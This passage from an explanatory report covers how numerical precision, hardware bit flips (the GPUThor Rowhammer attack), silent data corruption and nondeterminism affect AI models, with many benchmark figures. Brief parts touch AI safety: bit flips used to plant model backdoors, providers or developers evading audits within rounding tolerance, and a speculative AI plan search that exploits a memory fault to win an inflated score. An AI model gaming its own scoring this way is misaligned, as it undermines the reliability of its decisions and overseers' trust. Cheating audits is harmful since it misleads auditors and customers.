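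The same Toronto group then defeated the error correction. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported in September 2026 that their new attack, GPUThor, worked on four NVIDIA workstation cards and could also take over the computer. With error correction off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. With error correction on, it caused 387 double errors, which the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and two triple errors, which the hardware changed to the wrong value, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*. Valid patterns in such a code differ by at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then corrects the data to that pattern, as if only one bit had flipped.

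These figures also suggest that the attack is hard to hide. There were nearly 200 detected errors for every silent one, and on one card the attack forced a reset every two hours.

In its notice of 21 August, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with memory isolation, which restricts the parts of the computer's memory that a GPU can reach. Some memory also refreshes cells whose neighbours are accessed unusually often, or slows those accesses so that the cells can recover. None of these measures fully prevents the attack. TecnoAndroid reports that it remains feasible on the A100, an older server chip, and that a repair feature on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips slows it but does not block it. TechRadar found no available patch.

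The best reply is that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the victim's GPU. ilSoftware.it's *GPU NVIDIA sotto attacco* notes that GPUThor is therefore not a general remote attack, and that the risk is highest on workstations and cloud servers where people who don't trust each other share a GPU. A developer that keeps outsiders off its machines removes most of the danger. Sims knew of no attacks outside the laboratory. heise online contrasts the $600 Google paid for the April research with the $43,000 it sometimes pays for serious flaws in its browser.

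A loss of accuracy also makes a model less capable, so it isn't what people worried about powerful AI fear most. A hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, would be worse. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to plant one. In either case, the harm comes from unreliable memory that an attacker can exploit, and storing the numbers in more bits wouldn't prevent it.

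In a more speculative version of this risk, an AI's own search triggers a hardware fault, without a human attacker. Suppose an AI chooses between plans by running a program that scores them, and the data describing one plan happens to trigger a memory fault that produces an enormous score. A thorough enough search might find and select that plan. An AI that understood the problem would have a reason to prevent this, because a false score wouldn't bring about anything it wanted. It could score each promising plan again on different hardware, but it would have to think of this before its search triggered the fault.

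### Checking a result by computing it again

An auditor may want to check whether a developer trained a model as it claimed, or a customer may want to check whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper, compressed version. Either could repeat part of the computation and compare the results. If computers added numbers exactly, any difference would be evidence of an error or a false claim. But because computers round, the last bit of a sum can depend on the order of addition, so two runs of the same computation can differ even when nobody has cheated. The auditor or customer therefore has to tolerate small differences, and cheating that changes the results by less than that tolerance can go undetected.

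One way to check text output is to feed the claimed answer to a trusted copy of the model and see, at every token, whether the copy would have picked the same one. This is more informative than comparing two complete answers, because one different word in an answer changes everything after it. Li used this method to compare the laptop's model with output from an online version, and the two agreed on 123 of 141 tokens, or 87%. But the online version came from an earlier release, so Li couldn't tell how much of the disagreement was due to compression. An auditor who doesn't know exactly which version a provider is running would have the same difficulty.

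A tolerance can still catch large deviations. Suppose an honest rerun differs on 1% of tokens and a compressed substitute on 13%. Over 300 tokens, we would expect 3 and 39 differences, so a limit of 12 would almost always distinguish the two. This check would quickly catch a provider that replaced the whole model, but would probably miss one that altered one token in a thousand, because honest reruns already differ ten times as often.

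Training is harder to check because small differences affect every later step. An auditor could avoid much of this buildup by rerunning short segments between the developer's saved checkpoints. Suppose the rules allow the weights to deviate by ε in each segment. Ordinary rounding errors point in varying directions, so over 1,000 segments they would add up to about √1,000 × ε, or 32ε. A developer who pushed the weights in the same direction every time could move them by 1,000ε without breaking the rule in any segment. The auditor would have to add up the deviations across segments to detect this.

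Low precision sometimes removes the need for a tolerance. Li proved this for a component that selects which earlier parts of a text the model attends to. The component multiplies FP4 numbers and adds 128 products at a time. Each FP4 number is a multiple of 0.5 and at most 6, so each product is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36, or 144 quarters. The sum is therefore at most 128 × 144 = 18,432 quarters. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so even if the block scales make some products 512 times larger than others, every partial sum is exact and the order of addition makes no difference. In a test on a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, Li's faster 16-bit multiplication exactly matched the FP32 reference for all 1.078 billion scores.

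This guarantee doesn't extend easily to the rest of a model. In a layer that adds 5,120 products, it would hold only if the scales made some products at most 16 times larger than others. The limit is tighter for NVFP4, because its scales needn't be powers of two. Li's software also doesn't yet check that every input meets the conditions.

In this argument, unlike the other three, imprecision itself causes some of the harm, because exact sums would be the same in any order. But the harmful rounding happens during addition, and less precise inputs can reduce it. Developers can also make runs repeatable by fixing the order of addition, though this usually makes them slower. If they use stochastic rounding, they must also record the random numbers, and an auditor may need the same make of chip.

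## Which tasks need more precision

All four views depend on what a model loses when its arithmetic becomes less precise, but most of the evidence so far consists of averages. A loss gap of 1% could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from serious damage to a few abilities, such as multiplying long numbers or finding one sentence in a long document. Theorists have proved that some problems need more precision than others. Since 2025, researchers have also tested rounded models on separate tasks, and the tasks that suffer differ somewhat from those the theory would suggest.

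### Constant and logarithmic precision

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process the tokens of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Theorists ask which problems such a network could solve at every input length n with ideal weights. The answer depends on how many bits each internal value has. This number stays the same for all n under constant precision and grows in proportion to log n under logarithmic precision. For example, numbering the positions in an input takes 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and only 20 for a million.

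Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a logarithmic-precision transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length n. Each gate may count how many of its inputs are 1 and compare the count with a threshold. Unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false, such a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations or always determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

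Transformers with constant precision are weaker still. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that when these transformers answer immediately, they can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, whose circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that no AC⁰ circuit of polynomial size can determine whether most of its inputs are 1. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that one kind of fixed-precision transformer cannot check whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, another simple problem in TC⁰.

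### Adding and multiplying long numbers

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to arithmetic. The models had to write the answer straight away, leading digit first. The table shows how the size of a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to grow as the problem gets larger.

| Task | Logarithmic precision | Constant precision |
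|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | no growth | at most as n² |
| Adding many n-digit numbers | no growth | faster than any polynomial |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | at most as n² | faster than any polynomial |

Adding two numbers is manageable because each column total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, including the carry, however long the numbers are. Carries are the hard part because one can travel from the last digit to the first, as in 9,999 + 1. A carry reaches a column only if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. AND and OR gates can check this for every pair of columns, and the number of pairs grows as n² for n-digit numbers.

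Column totals grow as more numbers are added. A column of 1,000 digits can add up to 9,000, which takes 14 bits. Multiplication has the same problem because it involves adding many shifted rows. When two 100-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column contains 100 products of up to 81 each, so it can total 8,100, which takes 13 bits. BF16 can represent every whole number only up to 256, and FP4 only up to 4. A model can spread a total over several internal values, but it then has to combine them using equally limited values and a fixed number of layers. Feng and colleagues proved that no polynomial increase in size is enough at every length. Their proof relies on the majority problem, since a network that can add up n bits can also tell whether most of them are 1.

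A model needs less precision when it writes out intermediate steps, because the text serves as memory. For example, it can add 1,000 numbers by writing 999 running totals, adding only two numbers at a time. Each total is written in digits, so no internal value has to hold it. Choosing a definite digit also discards the small rounding errors made in computing it. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, provided the number of internal values per token grows with log n. If the number of steps is proportional to log n, the transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰, but with a polynomial number of steps it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers with logarithmic precision and a polynomial number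 of steps can solve exactly those problems, so writing out long reasoning removes most of the theoretical advantage of logarithmic precision over constant precision.

Later proofs need even less precision. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the number of mantissa bits constant. Only the attention weights need more precision as the number of steps grows, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of that number, which is about 5 for a trillion steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters can run any program if its context window, the text it can refer back to, is long enough. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that no fixed-precision transformer can do this.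 The two papers probably use different definitions, since the 2025 paper lets the context window grow with the problem.

However, extra size doesn't always make up for lower precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a transformer with constant width (the number of internal values per token) and logarithmic precision can solve more problems than one with constant precision and logarithmic width. The trade-off between bits and parameters in Kumar and colleagues' scaling law may therefore hold on average but fail for particular tasks.

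### What the proofs leave open

Every number format used in practice has a fixed number of bits, so which theorem applies to it is a matter of judgment. Li and colleagues count 16-bit and 32-bit numbers as constant precision. Feng and colleagues count 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as constant precision but 32-bit numbers as logarithmic, because modern inputs rarely exceed a few hundred thousand tokens. Most "4-bit models" store only their weights in 4 bits, so their internal values are much more precise than the low-precision theorem assumes.

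The theorems also concern exact answers at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short inputs, and that their result doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does. A proof that a model must fail at some length doesn't establish whether that length is 50 digits or 50 million. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't establish that training will produce them.

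Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, worked out exactly which patterns a fixed-precision transformer can recognise, and their experiments matched the theory. Transformers trained on those patterns also handled longer strings perfectly, but transformers trained on patterns outside that set consistently failed to do so.

Feng and colleagues' experiments support their theory less directly. They trained small transformers with 3 or 5 layers in FP32 and BF16, and the models in both formats added two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy. With three binary numbers, the FP32 models stayed accurate, while the BF16 models' accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits. The BF16 models also failed at shorter lengths in multiplication. The order of difficulty matches the theory, but the cause may be different. Three binary digits and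 a carry add up to at most 5, which BF16 represents exactly. The BF16 models may instead have learned less well, because training in 16 bits can lose small weight updates.

The team also rounded the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit integers. This made the model worse at all the arithmetic tasks, by nearly 20% when it added three long numbers. Further arithmetic training didn't always bring the 4-bit model back to the original's level. This weakness matters less in everyday use, because a model can use a calculator for long sums.

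### Mathematics, science and code

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, which should in theory make them less dependent on precision. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The table covers versions of Alibaba's Qwen that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 model. It shows the percentage-point change in average score from BF16, using whichever rounding method worked best.

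| Numbers rounded | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights to 4 bits | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Cache to 4 bits | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |
| Weights to 3 bits | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Cache to 3 bits | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |

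At 8 bits, any loss was too small to detect. The apparent gains are probably chance, inflated by picking the best of several methods. At 4 bits, rounding only the weights or only the cache lowered scores by less than 2 points, but also rounding the activations lowered the two smallest models' scores by about 10. Coarse rounding hurt larger models less.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table is for the 32-billion-parameter model with weights, activations and cache all in 4 bits. It compares plain MXFP4 with FlatQuant, a method that evens out the outliers before rounding.

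| Test | BF16 | MXFP4 | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| AIME-120 (competition mathematics) | 61.7 | 35.8 | 57.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 54.9 | 33.6 | 54.9 |

MXFP4 lowered the model's scores by 26 points on competition problems and 21 points in programming, but a test of school mathematics alone would have shown almost no loss. FlatQuant recovered most of these losses without using more bits. The remaining losses, 5 of the 120 competition problems and 12 of the 198 science questions, could partly be due to chance. The choice of method mattered even more in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose average score fell from 63.3 to 2.9 with plain MXFP4. Liu and colleagues traced the fragility of the two smallest Qwen models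 to huge outliers in the layers that produce the attention cache.

Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning may also need more precision than those that learned by imitation. Using 3-bit weights cut the accuracy of QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, by about 15% on the competition problems, compared with 10% for the imitation-trained model of the same size. That is only one pair of models, but developers now use reinforcement learning widely. Even so, a large model with low-precision weights usually outperforms a small one with higher-precision weights. A 32-billion-parameter model in 3 bits uses about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16, and it scored about 17 points higher in programming.

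### Longer answers

Small errors have more chances to matter in a long output, such as a plan with many steps. A model can word a correct step in many ways, so most changes to single tokens do no harm. The damage depends on where the changes occur.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that a 16-bit model and its 3-bit version assigned to each possible next token in the same text. The probabilities differed most where the 16-bit model was already unsure. The most affected tokens included "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which start a new line of thought, while mathematical and formatting tokens changed least. So in a model that writes out its steps, low-precision weights mainly disturb the choice of whether to keep reasoning, and do less harm to the calculations.

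In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 3-bit weights cut the score on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased the average length of its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Wrong answers rose from 72 to 265. Cases where the model found the right answer during its reasoning but failed to settle on it rose from 19 to 139, accounting for about 62% of the increase. Lotfi and colleagues then made 50 words of hesitation less likely by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores the model assigned them. Across all the models and methods they tried, this shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% and removed up to 58% of these errors, so some of the lost score could be recovered without using more bits.

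Quantized models don't generally write more to reach the same score. Liu and colleagues found that models with 4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache or 8 bits throughout gave answers about as long as those of BF16 models. Coarser rounding made the answers longer and still lowered the scores, especially in small models. When the researchers forced models to reason for longer, the quantized ones gained less than the BF16 ones.

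### Long inputs

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*. The two 8-bit methods lowered average scores across all tasks by less than 1 point, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The losses were larger when the model had to find items hidden in a long text. They also grew with length, and the average loss reached 23% at 128,000 tokens. The 4-bit methods rounded only the weights, so their losses can't have come from a low-precision attention cache.

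A small error in an attention score can matter more in a longer text. Attention gives each token a share proportional to e^s, where s is the token's score. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 11.8 and all the others have 0. Its share is 94% among 8,000 other tokens and 51% among 128,000. If rounding lowers its score by 1, its share falls to 86% in the short text and 28% in the long one. Rounding can also erase the shares themselves. If attention is spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, each share is 0.0005, which the FP8 format E4M3 rounds to zero unless software rescales it first.

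Results again vary widely around the averages. With one 4-bit method, BNB-nf4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 59% on a multilingual search task, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gained 0.6%. Accuracy in other languages fell by up to five times as much as in English. Even at 8 bits, the larger Llama lost 11.1% with one method on questions about whole books, but models averaged only about 30% on that test, where guessing would give 25%. The method also matters on tests without long inputs. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), scores for Google's Gemma3-27B fell by about 20% on two general tests after rounding with AWQ, and fell less with GPTQ.

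### Work in many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. Coarse rounding could be expected to hurt an agent more than a model that answers single questions, because an agent combines long inputs with long outputs. Test results for Qwen3.8-27B fit this expectation. One 3-bit version scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 97.7% in BF16, but it solved only 63% as many tasks as the BF16 model on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take about 150 tool calls each. Kim (2026) quotes these figures from other developers' tests in *NariQ* and argues that the usual rounding methods are at fault.

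Those methods typically tune the rounding using short pieces of web text. Kim instead used recordings of the BF16 model working as an agent and counted errors only on the tokens the model had written. The software then gave more bits to the parts of the network where errors did the most harm. The table shows tasks solved for DeepSWE and scores out of 100 for the other tests.

| Bits per weight | DeepSWE | Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | AIME | MGSM (multilingual school mathematics) | RealWorldQA (questions about images) |
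|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 82.4 |
| 3.0 | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| 2.5 | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| 2.0 | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 80.9 |

If this result holds up, models can do long tasks with fewer than 3 bits per weight, and a capable agent fits into 8.4 gigabytes. But Kim tested his own method, on one model, with a single attempt at each DeepSWE task. The margin of error is wide enough that a loss of several points could go undetected. He also kept the activations and the attention cache in higher precision.

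Final scores can miss errors that an agent recovers from during a task. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handle customer requests in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*. With 4-bit weights, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed 65.4% of simulated telephone-company tasks, compared with 66.7% in BF16. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a task, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. In a real system, a failed call may be harmless, or it may delete a customer's record.

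The 4-bit model made the same mistakes as the BF16 model more often, but it invented almost no new tools. The increase was therefore small for models that rarely made these mistakes at BF16. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose only from 0.38% to 0.47%. Rounding the weights to 8 bits didn't significantly raise the rate in any model on these tasks.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar change in how models work. With its weights reduced to 4 bits by AWQ, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved no problems at the first attempt, down from 17, but solved 25 by running and revising its code, up from 10. None of the four models tested lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but even the best solved only 14% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*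 (2026) reports no consistent difference in how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models recover when a tool fails.

Researchers have tested low-precision activations and caches much less in agents. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) includes four comparisons of NVFP4 with BF16 on programming and command-line tasks, but treats them as exploratory and doesn't claim that the formats are equivalent.

### What goes first, and dangerous abilities

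Using 8-bit numbers rarely reduces performance on particular tasks. With 4-bit weights, losses appear first in searches through long texts, in languages other than English and in tool calls, which fail more often. Performance on hard reasoning drops at 3-bit weights or 4-bit activations, most of all in small models. In Kim's 2-bit version, the score for questions about images fell by only 1.5 points, while the score for competition mathematics fell by 11.7 points and the number of completed programming tasks fell by a quarter.

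This order isn't fixed, because developers can choose which abilities to protect and could keep a single skill at the expense of others. An earlier 2-bit version, which Kim had tuned only on programming, scored 77.3% on competition mathematics. Adding general material to the tuning raised the score to 86.0%.

None of these studies measured abilities that people usually consider dangerous, such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons or manipulating people. Results on the most similar tasks suggest that lower precision would affect some of these abilities more than others. Breaking into a computer network resembles long command-line work, which degrades early as precision falls below 4 bits unless the rounding method suits the task. Help with biological weapons would draw partly on the kind of knowledge tested by GPQA Diamond, where scores fell 6 points with 4-bit activations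 even under the better method. Manipulation may need only short conversations, in which rounding errors have little chance to build up.

This evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect that 4-bit weights alone would remove a dangerous ability from a large model. The 16-bit version is usually more capable, so a developer who tests only a coarsely rounded copy could underestimate what the original can do, particularly on long tasks.

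## How much random error models tolerate

Models tolerate a lot of random error, such as errors that appear only when one chip runs hot or a server is busy, but a single large error at the wrong moment can ruin a training run. Developers can't measure the effect of these errors before releasing a model, the way they can measure the effect of rounding it to 4 bits.

### How a fault gets into a calculation

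Error correction can repair most flipped bits in a chip's memory. The circuits that do the arithmetic often have less protection, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that faults in unprotected logic can corrupt results without warning. Some faults come from small manufacturing defects that matter only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Others occur when circuits wear out or, occasionally, when radiation flips a bit.

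The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit flips. A BF16 number has eight exponent bits, which stand for 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the bit that stands for k multiplies or divides the number by 2^k. If a model's weight is 0.015625 (2⁻⁶), a plausible size, flipping the lowest exponent bit halves it, while flipping the highest multiplies it by 2^128, to about 5 × 10³⁶.

| Flipped bit | New value | Effect |
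|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0157 | 0.8% larger |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0234 | 50% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.0156 | reversed |
| Exponent bit for 1 | 0.0078 | halved |
| Exponent bit for 4 | 0.25 | 16 times larger |
| Exponent bit for 8 | 0.00006 | 256 times smaller |
| Exponent bit for 128 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹²⁸ times larger |

Only one of the sixteen possible flips makes the weight enormous. Four others shrink it to almost nothing, which a network can usually tolerate, since 4-bit rounding also turns many small weights into zero. Most random flips in a weight are therefore harmless. But the highest exponent bit is 0 in every BF16 number smaller than 2, so nearly every weight in a model has one bit that could ruin a calculation if flipped, and this is the bit a Rowhammer attacker wants to flip.

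### Faults in data centres

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of Google's processor cores occasionally returned wrong results, even though they had passed their manufacturing tests and seemed fine. Most software doesn't allow for such errors, because it assumes that a processor either works or stops. The Google team called these cores mercurial. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were each finding a few of them per several thousand machines. Mercurial cores were hard to identify because a small change in the software could greatly change how often they failed.

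AI training runs have since had similar faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from two companies. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that one such fault occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both companies could count only the faults they noticed. Meta's figure works out to about one fault per 400 years of GPU operation. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, the six were 1.4% of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions, so the run must have stopped about eight times a day for other reasons.

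### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues studied the effects of unnoticed faults using fifteen machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine running the same training job. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines always produced identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

On the worst of the fifteen machines, 2.9% of the numbers coming out of the attention layers were wrong, while on thirteen of them the figure was below 1 in 50,000. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large. The errors came in bursts separated by long clean periods. One machine rarely made errors when the team compared the output of every layer, but made them at every step when the team checked less often. The frequent checks had slowed the machine down, and the fault apparently depended on a heavy load,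 so such faults are hard to catch because checking for them makes them rarer.

The errors had little effect on learning. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size, and in pretraining the loss was nearly identical to that on a healthy machine. The weights drifted away from those trained on the healthy machine, but they drifted about as fast on machines with few errors as on machines with many. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only shifts training onto a slightly different path, and that the two models then diverge without needing further faults.

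Training that diverges because of hardware errors doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on several question-answering tasks. On CosmosQA, one of these tasks, most of the models trained on faulty machines answered about 5% of questions or fewer differently from the model trained on a healthy machine. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers.

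The exception was one machine where the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every question wrong. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, so training had time to recover. Yet in the earlier measurements, the machine whose model failed had computed fewer than two values in a billion incorrectly. The machine with 2.9% wrong attention values produced a model that scored 90.6%, compared with 90.8% on healthy hardware. The error rates may have differed between the two experiments, but a gap this wide suggests that there is no single error rate at which training fails, and that the size and timing of the errors matter more.

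In a large run, small errors would matter even less because training averages the gradients from many machines. If one machine in 2,000 returned a gradient that was off by 5.1%, the average would be off by roughly 0.003%. Averaging would not fix an error as large as 10³⁶, which is still about 5 × 10³² after division by 2,000.

The cloud company finds defective machines with stress tests and a short training job whose correct results it already knows, but it can run these only when no customer is using the machine. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the matrix multiplications, but these did not detect the faults reliably. They concluded that repeating part of the computation may be the best check.

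### Errors inserted on purpose

Defective machines are rare, so other researchers insert errors into healthy ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) did this while pretraining Llama models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Faults that began in one place could cause brief jumps in the loss, permanent changes in the weights, or "not a number" (NaN) values. NaN values spread quickly because any sum that includes one is also NaN. Repeating the latest training step whenever the software detected a suspicious update largely prevented the damage.

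The harm a fault does also depends on where it occurs. In tests on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that forward-pass faults did lasting harm when they hit the queries and keys, which determine which earlier tokens a token attends to. A likely reason is that a token's attention weight relative to the others grows exponentially with its score, which is computed from the queries and keys. If an error raises a token's score by 20, its relative weight becomes about 500 million times too large, and it takes nearly all the attention.

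In the backward pass, the harm depended mainly on the exponents of the gradients. A flip can enlarge a number by more than 50% only by turning an exponent bit from 0 to 1. In a gradient of 2⁻³⁰, the exponent bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. The same bit is 1 in the table's weight of 2⁻⁶, so flipping it shrinks the weight by the same factor. Xia and colleagues therefore rescaled the gradients, recomputed the query and key calculations, and monitored the rest. Training then stayed close to a fault-free run, whether they inserted few faults or many, and took 1.65 to 6.76% longer.

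### Chips that are always noisy

Analog in-memory computing makes small errors in every calculation. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies each input as a voltage. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and a shared wire adds up the currents. Multiplying inside the memory saves the time and energy that digital chips spend moving weights.

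The drawback is noise, because the cells don't hold exactly the values they should. Suppose two cells should hold 0.50 and 0.20, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The correct sum is 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10. If the cells actually hold 0.52 and 0.19, the chip returns 0.52 + 0.57 = 1.09. Conductances also drift, so the answer can change from one week to the next.

Developers can make a network tolerate this by adding similar noise to its weights during training, so that it learns weights that still work when each is slightly off. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an early version of the method that matched the accuracy of ordinary software on image-recognition networks, though these were small. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), Büchel and colleagues retrained language models this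 way on a large scale in 2025, and the language models in that and similar work had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Retraining a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) instead kept the original weights fixed on the analog chip and trained a small set of additional weights to adapt to the task and the noise. They tested this on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Analog cells can hold only a limited number of distinct values, so the software accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change a cell, much as master weights do in low-precision training. The method improved predictions under several noise settings, but they compared it with other noisy training, so the results don't show how far the models remained behind digital ones.

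Analog networks are therefore good evidence that models can learn to tolerate constant, moderate noise, but weak evidence about faulty digital chips, whose errors are rarer, larger and harder to simulate in training.

### Different answers from healthy chips

Healthy digital chips can also give different results for the same calculation, because they don't always add numbers in the same order, and after rounding (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, which users can't control, so the changes look random to them. A common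 explanation is that the order varies because the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

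On harder tasks, the differences can change the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviations of the results on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition across these twelve settings.

| Model | Score in BF16 (points) | Score in FP16 (points) | Score in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
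|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's score varied by about 1 point. The two DeepSeek models reason at length, which gives them more chances to diverge, and their two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied. For example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one setting but trailed it by 0.01 points in another. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which exaggerates the difference in length.

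This variation makes a single test result less trustworthy but doesn't make the model weaker on average. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, sampled 32 answers per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average score on AIME 2024 was 29.9 in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32.

Developers can remove the variation if they accept slower software. Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds with these routines, up from 26. The routines still give different results on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) removes that difference by using only a standardized operation that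 every chip rounds the same way.

Computing everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the problem but doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore stored the weights in 16 bits and converted each one to FP32 just before use, which took 34% less memory than full FP32. On the 500-problem test, fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged, compared with over 90% in BF16.

### When sampling and training disagree

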